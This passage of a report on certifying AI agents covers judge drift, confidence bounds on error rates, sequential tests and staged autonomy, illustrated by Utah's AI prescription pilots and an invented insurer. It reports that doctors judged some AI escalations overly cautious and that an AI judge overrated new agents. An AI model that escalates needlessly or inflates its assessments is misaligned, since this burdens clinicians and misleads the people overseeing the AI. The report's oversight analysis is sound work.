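People, unlike AI judges, may remember an anchor and repeat their old verdict, which would hide any drift. To reduce this risk, the firm can change the names and dates, scatter the anchors through the ordinary queue, and replace only a few each time. Chen and colleagues showed that fixed references can correct human drift. For each frequently judged model, they estimated the monthly change in raters' strictness from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average upward trend in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

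Checking the anchors every week also makes false alarms more likely. A test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time will give at least one in 93% of years if the evaluator runs it on fresh scores each week. Li found that a common version of this practice raised an alarm in 75% of trials in which nothing had changed. The alternative works like a series of fair bets that the judge has changed. The evaluator starts with an imaginary £1 and stakes part of it on each new anchor score. If the judge has not changed, the chance that the money ever reaches £20 is at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks.

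The firm has to compare results by type of claim to separate a change in the agent from a change in the tasks. Suppose the agent improves from 95% to 96% on routine claims and from 55% to 60% on hard ones, while the share of hard claims rises from 20% to 50%. Its overall rate falls from 87% to 78% even though it improved on both types of claim. Zhang and Esposito could not make this comparison because the interview recordings included no information about the job or the candidate.

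The comparison needs enough ratings of each type of claim. With 40 hard claims, a 55% success rate is uncertain by about 15 points either way, so the firm should score hard claims at a higher rate than other claims. Some types may also need more raters. In *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, Gui (2026) had 24 versions of an automated scorer mark exam essays, and found a dependability of 0.88 for the essays with the most predictable wording and 0.84 for those with the least predictable. The difference is small, but the second group would need more scorers to reach the same target.

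If the rates within each type have changed, the insurer can run the same closed claims through the current agent and have supervisors score the new drafts. The expected pattern depends on what caused the change.

| What changed | New claims, by type | Closed claims, run again | Anchor drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of claims | Same | Same | Same |
| Claims within a type became harder | Lower | Same | Same |
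| The agent | Changed | Changed | Same |
| The supervisors or the scoring conditions | Changed | Changed | Changed |

The table does not cover the way the Remote Labor Index judge failed. That judge had not changed, so its scores on old work would have stayed the same, and the third row would have suggested that the new agents had improved far more than they had. Anchors taken from an old agent show only how well supervisors catch that agent's mistakes. So whenever the agent changes, an assessor has to grade some of the new agent's drafts, and the firm has to add them to the anchor set.

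## Granting, limiting and withdrawing permission to work

Suppose the insurer's scores for its claims agent are up to date, and assessors have graded a random sample of the drafts. The directors still have to decide which drafts the agent may send unchecked, and what would make them bring the check back. (All figures about the insurer in this section are invented.)

### Setting the limit by the cost of an error

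A check is worth keeping if the errors it prevents would cost more than the check does. Let *p* be the agent's error rate, *s* the share of errors that supervisors catch, *L* the cost of an error that gets through, and *r* the cost of checking one draft. The average check prevents a loss of *p* × *s* × *L*, so it stops paying for itself when

*p* < *r* / (*s* × *L*).

If a check costs £4, supervisors catch half the errors and an error costs £200, the break-even error rate for checking is 4 / (0.5 × 200), or 4%. The cost of an error has to include what the customer loses, because otherwise an underpayment that nobody disputes would count as a saving.

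The limit depends on the kind of letter, so the firm needs to decide on each kind separately. The last figure for each kind in the table is the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate.

| Kind of letter | Cost of an error | Limit | Errors that assessors found | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a missing photograph | £20 | 40% | 3 in 60 | 12% | End the check |
| Payment for a window | £100 | 8% | 6 in 200 | 5.8% | End the check |
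| Payment for water damage | £200 | 4% | 10 in 400 | 4.2% | Keep checking |
| Refusal after a fire | £8,000 | 0.1% | 0 in 100 | 3.0% | Keep checking |

The agent was wrong on 19 of 760 drafts (2.5%), but no single decision based on that average would suit all four kinds of draft. The agent may send photograph requests unchecked, although 5% of them were wrong, but it may not send fire refusals, even though the assessors found no errors in them.

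The water-damage letters failed only because the firm used the upper bound. Their observed error rate was 2.5%, and a firm that wanted only to minimise its expected costs would use that estimate and end the check. The argument for using the bound is that wrongly keeping the check is easier to undo than wrongly ending it. Keeping an unnecessary check for another month costs £4 a draft and produces more evidence, whereas ending a necessary one lets errors through and stops the scoring that would have revealed them. If assessors graded another 400 water claims and again found 10 errors, the bound would fall to 3.6% and the agent would pass.

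The formula gives a strange result when supervisors catch few errors. If they caught only 10%, the limit for water damage would rise to 20%. That would mean the check was a waste of money, not that a 20% error rate was acceptable. The firm would need a better check or a person to do the work.

### Rare and serious errors

An agent with error rate *p* gets through *n* cases without an error with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper 95% bound after a clean record is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

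*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or roughly 3/*n*.

If reviewers catch only half of the errors, a clean record is evidence that the rate of noticed errors is low, and the upper bound on the true error rate is twice what it would be if they caught every error.

| Cases reviewed, no serious error seen | Bound if reviewers catch every error | Bound if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
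| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The insurer would therefore need about 3,000 fire refusals, all graded by assessors who miss nothing, to show that the error rate is below 0.1%. It may not have that many in a decade. If nobody in the office can recognise a certain error, such as paying for a slow leak, cases graded as correct cannot show how rare that error is, however many there are.

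Pooling different kinds of work makes the upper bound on the error rate look lower than it is for each kind. If an agent handles 250 cases without an error, spread evenly over ten kinds of work, there are only 25 cases of each kind, and the error rate for any one kind could still be 11%.

If even one occurrence of an error would be intolerable, it is better to make the error impossible than to estimate its frequency. The insurer can program its payment tool to reject any payment on a lapsed policy, whatever the agent requests. It can also cap how much the agent may pay and send every refusal of a fire claim to an assessor.

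### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has been making this kind of decision about AI systems that prescribe medicine. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. Since January 2026 it has allowed Doctronic, a telehealth company, to use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The patient proves their identity, photographs the old prescription label and answers questions about side effects and other medicines. The AI then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The AI is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew a controlled drug.

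The contract removes the doctors' check in stages (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). Two later pilots have a similar plan. In one, Legion's AI renews psychiatric medicines (Utah Department of Commerce). In the other, Nolla's AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

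| Company | Doctor approves before issue | Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Later checks | Required agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month | None stated |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | 100 patients | 500 patients | Weekly sample | None reported |

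Accounts of these stages differ. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, then a 10% random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives 10% for the second stage but places random sampling in the third. For Nolla, Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026) ends the second stage at the 500th patient, so that stage would cover 400 patients.

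The difference matters most for Doctronic's riskier drugs. The contract lists 192 drugs in nine classes, so 250 renewals per class would mean 2,250 in all. Only five are in the class that prevents blood clots. If 250 patients were spread evenly over the list, about seven would be taking one of these. Seven patients without an error would not rule out an error rate of up to 35%.

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately, arguing that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient. The board also wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a doctor was still approving every renewal.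 It added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI would have to show consistent safety before each new stage, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot.

The reply defends the first stage well, but the board also worried about the later ones, in which prescriptions go out before any doctor has seen them. Its objections had some effect. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed changes that amount to certification by type of task. They would take drugs for irregular heartbeats off the list and, for three of the clot-preventing drugs, add questions about bleeding before every refill, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year after that. By July, the state had removed several medicines, including one for irregular heartbeats, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready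 to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

### What Doctronic's agreement figures support

In May, Utah released results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then read the case. At least one doctor approved the renewal in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor. Doctors considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

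The figures are easier to judge as shares of all cases.

| | Doctor would renew | Doctor wanted more information or an escalation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 65.5% | 6.5% | 72% |
| AI escalated | 8.7% | 19.3% | 28% |
| Total | 74.2% | 25.8% | 100% |

Doctors wanted something more than a simple renewal in 25.8% of cases, and the AI recommended renewal in a quarter of these (6.5 / 25.8). If we accept the second doctor's opinion, the share falls to a tenth. This share is the closest figure in the results to a false-pass rate, and it is less reassuring than 91% or 97%. Renewal was not necessarily dangerous in these cases, since a doctor may want a test result for a patient who turns out to be fine. In an earlier status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that none of the disagreements Doctronic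 had analysed rated above "minor-to-moderate risk" and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

The 97% comes from a procedure that could only raise the approval rate, because a second doctor read only the cases that the first had declined to approve. Suppose each doctor independently catches half of the unsafe renewals. One doctor would let 50% of them through, but accepting a renewal if either doctor approves would let through 75%. According to Fierce Healthcare's account of the state's data sheet, the second doctor usually disagreed with the request for more information. The first doctors may have been too cautious, or the second too lenient. To find out, the state could have second doctors read a random sample of the approved renewals without knowing the first verdict.

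The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they were reviewing a decision the AI had already made, using information the AI had gathered. They could notice a bad conclusion more easily than a question the AI had failed to ask. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently, and warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. Planted errors, which Dong and colleagues used in their experiment, would be a good test here. The state could mix some unsafe requests into the doctors' queue and measure how many they catch.

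Evidence from before the launch is weaker still. Doctronic compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations and found that the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them. Those consultations involved diagnosing new complaints, not judging whether a long-standing prescription was still suitable. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted in March that no independent evaluation was planned. The state has since begun one, but the published agreement rates come from the company's doctors. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first stage, although the company had said in July that it expected to move to full automation soon. In October, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that the state was adding outside evaluators along with new pilots.

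If the two companies' rates are comparable, Doctronic would have fallen short of Legion's pass marks at 91% agreement, and even at 97%. But Legion's rule applies to the observed average and leaves no margin for chance. It allows four disagreements in the first 250 requests, and with four, the true disagreement rate could still be 3.6%. An AI that doctors disagree with 3% of the time has about a 13% chance of passing this stage. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%, Legion could allow at most one disagreement in 250 requests. To show that it is below 1% in the second stage, Legion could allow at most four in 1,000, instead of nine.

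Nolla's first stage is the shortest, at 100 patients. If the AI makes no serious errors in that stage, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3.0%. No serious errors across all 600 patients in the first two stages would lower that limit to 0.5%. A lower standard is defensible because a wrong acne cream usually does less harm than a wrong heart drug. The AI can choose only from approved treatments, and the pilot excludes tablets and severe acne. But Nolla's AI also has to recognise the condition from photographs and answers, whereas Doctronic's starts from a prescription that a clinician has already written. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, but this figure has the same limitations as Doctronic's.

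All three companies use qualified clinicians as raters. If an insurer's manager has never assessed a claim, having that manager review 250 cases, as in Utah, would produce weaker evidence. The insurer would first need grades from claims assessors or a trial with planted errors.

### Checking samples after release

Once a firm stops checking every case, it has to rely on a sample to find new errors. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 cases a month and each has a 1% chance of a serious error. A 10% sample of 100 cases has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no serious errors. For a 5% sample, which Doctronic's contract also permits, the chance is 61%. If the sample contained none, the reviewers would report no serious errors that month, although about ten patients had received a wrong prescription.

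On average, a 10% sample includes one error in ten, so about ten errors occur by the time a reviewer sees the first. If reviewers recognise only half of the errors they see, about 20 occur by the time they recognise one. The difference between the two accounts of Doctronic's second stage is therefore large. Finding no errors in a review of all 1,000 patients would put the error rate below 0.3%, whereas finding none in a 10% sample of them would only put it below 3.0%.

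A firm can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling riskier cases more often. An insurer, for example, might review 2% of photograph requests and half of large payments, choosing cases at random within each group and weighting the results to account for the different sampling rates.

### Looking at the results repeatedly

Directors waiting to release an agent will want to check the results every week and stop testing as soon as they are good enough, which makes a lucky pass more likely. Suppose the limit is 3% and the insurer calculates the upper bound after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 graded drafts. The agent passes if it has made no errors in the first 100 drafts, or at most one in 200, three in 300, six in 400 or eight in 500. An agent whose true error rate is exactly 3% has no more than a 5% chance of passing at any one of these checks, but a 10% chance of passing at least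 one. More checks would raise that chance further.

After release, a running average hides a recent rise in the error rate. If the agent made 20 errors in its first 2,000 sampled drafts and its error rate then rose to 5%, the average after another 100 drafts would be only 1.2%.

A sequential bound remains valid however often the firm looks. One version works like the imaginary bets that Li used to detect a change in an AI judge. The insurer starts with £1 and bets that the agent's error rate is 1% and not 3%. After each correct draft, it multiplies the money by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. After each error, it multiplies it by 0.01/0.03, so it loses two thirds. If the true rate is 3%, the money neither grows nor shrinks on average:

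0.97 × (0.99/0.97) + 0.03 × (0.01/0.03) = 1.

A firm can test an agent by keeping a notional balance that starts at £1. Each correct draft raises the balance by about 2.06%, and each error cuts it to a third. If the agent's true error rate is 3%, the balance stays at £1 on average, and if the rate is higher, it shrinks on average. An agent with an error rate of 3% or more therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, so the firm can check after every draft and release the agent as soon as it gets there. An agent that makes no errors reaches £20 after 147 drafts, and each error adds about 54 more correct drafts. If the firm checked only once, at a point fixed in advance, it would need only 99 drafts without an error, so checking after every draft requires about 50 more.

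To decide when to restore the check, the firm can reverse the bet. Each error in the sample now triples the money, and each correct draft reduces it by 2%. If the error rate is still 1% or lower, the chance of ever reaching £20 is again at most 5%. The firm should start again with £1 each quarter, because otherwise a long period with few errors would leave it almost nothing to bet with if the agent got worse. The risk of a false alarm is then up to 5% each quarter.

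Even this method is slow when errors are rare. If the error rate rises from 1% to 3%, it takes roughly 250 sampled drafts to trigger the alarm. With a 10% sample, the agent will have handled 2,500 claims by then and made about 75 errors. The firm should therefore suspend permission for a kind of work after one serious error, such as a payment on a lapsed policy, and find out what happened without waiting for a statistical test.

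Some proposals require much less human checking before release. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) asks an AI system each question several times, takes the most frequent answer and has a person mark it right or wrong, for 50 to 100 questions. The system's "reliability level" is the number marked right divided by one more than the number checked, so 50 right answers out of 50 give 50/51, or 98%. But this guarantee holds on average over many possible batches of questions. For this one batch, the 95% bound is weaker and allows an error rate of up to 5.8%. The method was tested on single questions and answers, and it assumes that the person can recognise a right answer.

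### When a certificate should lapse

A certificate should name the version the firm tested and expire when any part of that version changes, including the instructions and the documents the agent consults. This question has already come up at Doctronic. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the AI to approve more renewals now that doctors have called many escalations overly cautious. If the AI began renewing exactly those cases, renewals would rise from 72% to about 81% of all cases. About one renewal in nine would then be a kind of case the old version sent to a doctor, and the 91% agreement rate would not cover these renewals. The state has said it is in no hurry for the AI to become less cautious.

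TechTarget quotes a commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford, who uses "scope creep" for the wider risk that a vendor will substantially change a tool after an organisation adopts it, with less scrutiny than at the start. Regular updates are expected under Doctronic's contract, which also provides for using clinical outcomes to train the AI, so the evidence from the first 250 patients may soon be about an earlier version of the system.

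Collecting all the evidence again after every small update would be expensive and might discourage a vendor from fixing known faults. The insurer can often carry over part of the old evidence by running both versions on the same closed claims and comparing their decisions and payments by computer. Suppose the old version's error rate was at most 3.0%, and the two versions decide 500 randomly chosen claims identically. They would then decide at most 0.6% of claims differently, so the new version's error rate is at most 3.6%. The first two bounds each have 95% confidence, so the combined bound has at least 90%. If 12 decisions differ, an assessor has to read only those 12 to find out whether the update made the decisions better or worse.

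This shortcut works for decisions, but a new version may also word its letters differently or ask customers different questions. A person has to review those changes. If many decisions differ, or the agent gets new tools or new kinds of work, the old certificate should end and the agent should return to full checking.

A certificate also needs an end date, because vendors sometimes change a model without notice and the mix of tasks shifts. Doctronic's contract lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more, and Nolla's pilot ends on 5 October 2027. Because a system can change in a day, the end date should only back up the rule about updates.

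### For and against staged autonomy

Staged autonomy gives an agent more freedom as evidence accumulates. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes three levels for medicine. At first the AI only flags possible problems, then it makes recommendations that people review, and finally it acts directly in a few clearly defined situations under continued supervision. The proposal has not been tested in a trial, but it bases permission on what the evidence covers instead of on a general impression of quality.

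The strongest argument for granting permission in stages is that some evidence comes only from real use. Closed cases cannot show how a patient will answer the AI's questions, or whether people who choose an AI service resemble other patients. The state's May memorandum cites this uncertainty about Doctronic's users as a reason to continue the pilot. Waiting can also harm patients. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed, though trouble getting renewals explains only some of these deaths. It also notes that Utah pharmacists may already give emergency refills from dispensing records alone, so the AI should be compared with ordinary practice, not with a perfect doctor. It concedes that missing information matters most for chronic conditions, which are the ones Doctronic treats.

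However, a good record at one stage is only partial evidence for the next. While doctors approve every renewal, they correct the AI's mistakes before they reach patients, so an absence of harm may be due to the doctors. Doctors may also get used to approving, which would raise the agreement rate even if the AI had not improved. A schedule based on the number of patients leads people to expect the AI to be promoted, especially when the contract sets no pass mark. Once a company has built its business on the next stage, it will find it hard to return to the previous one.

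Expanding an AI's permissions in stages also exposes people to errors that the earlier stage was too small to reveal. Suppose 0.5% of an AI's prescription renewals are seriously wrong. There is a 29% chance that the first 250 cases contain no such error, so the AI may well be promoted. The next 1,000 cases will almost certainly contain some, about five on average, and doctors who review every case will probably find them, but only after the prescriptions have gone out. Supporters can say that the system worked because the second stage caught what the first had missed, though opponents can object that five patients were harmed to obtain the evidence.

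Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have required data on refills before the launch. This is a reasonable demand because an AI, unlike a trainee doctor who has to learn on patients, can first process thousands of old renewal requests, and independent doctors can judge the results without seeing its recommendations. Staged release is easier to defend if it follows such a test and is used only to learn what cannot be learned from old cases.

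The insurer can go further because a payment can be delayed, unlike the effect of a tablet that a patient has already swallowed. In its second stage, it could hold each unchecked letter for a day while assessors grade a random half of them. An error they find would then delay the customer by only a day, and the firm would still learn how the agent performs when no supervisor corrects its drafts.
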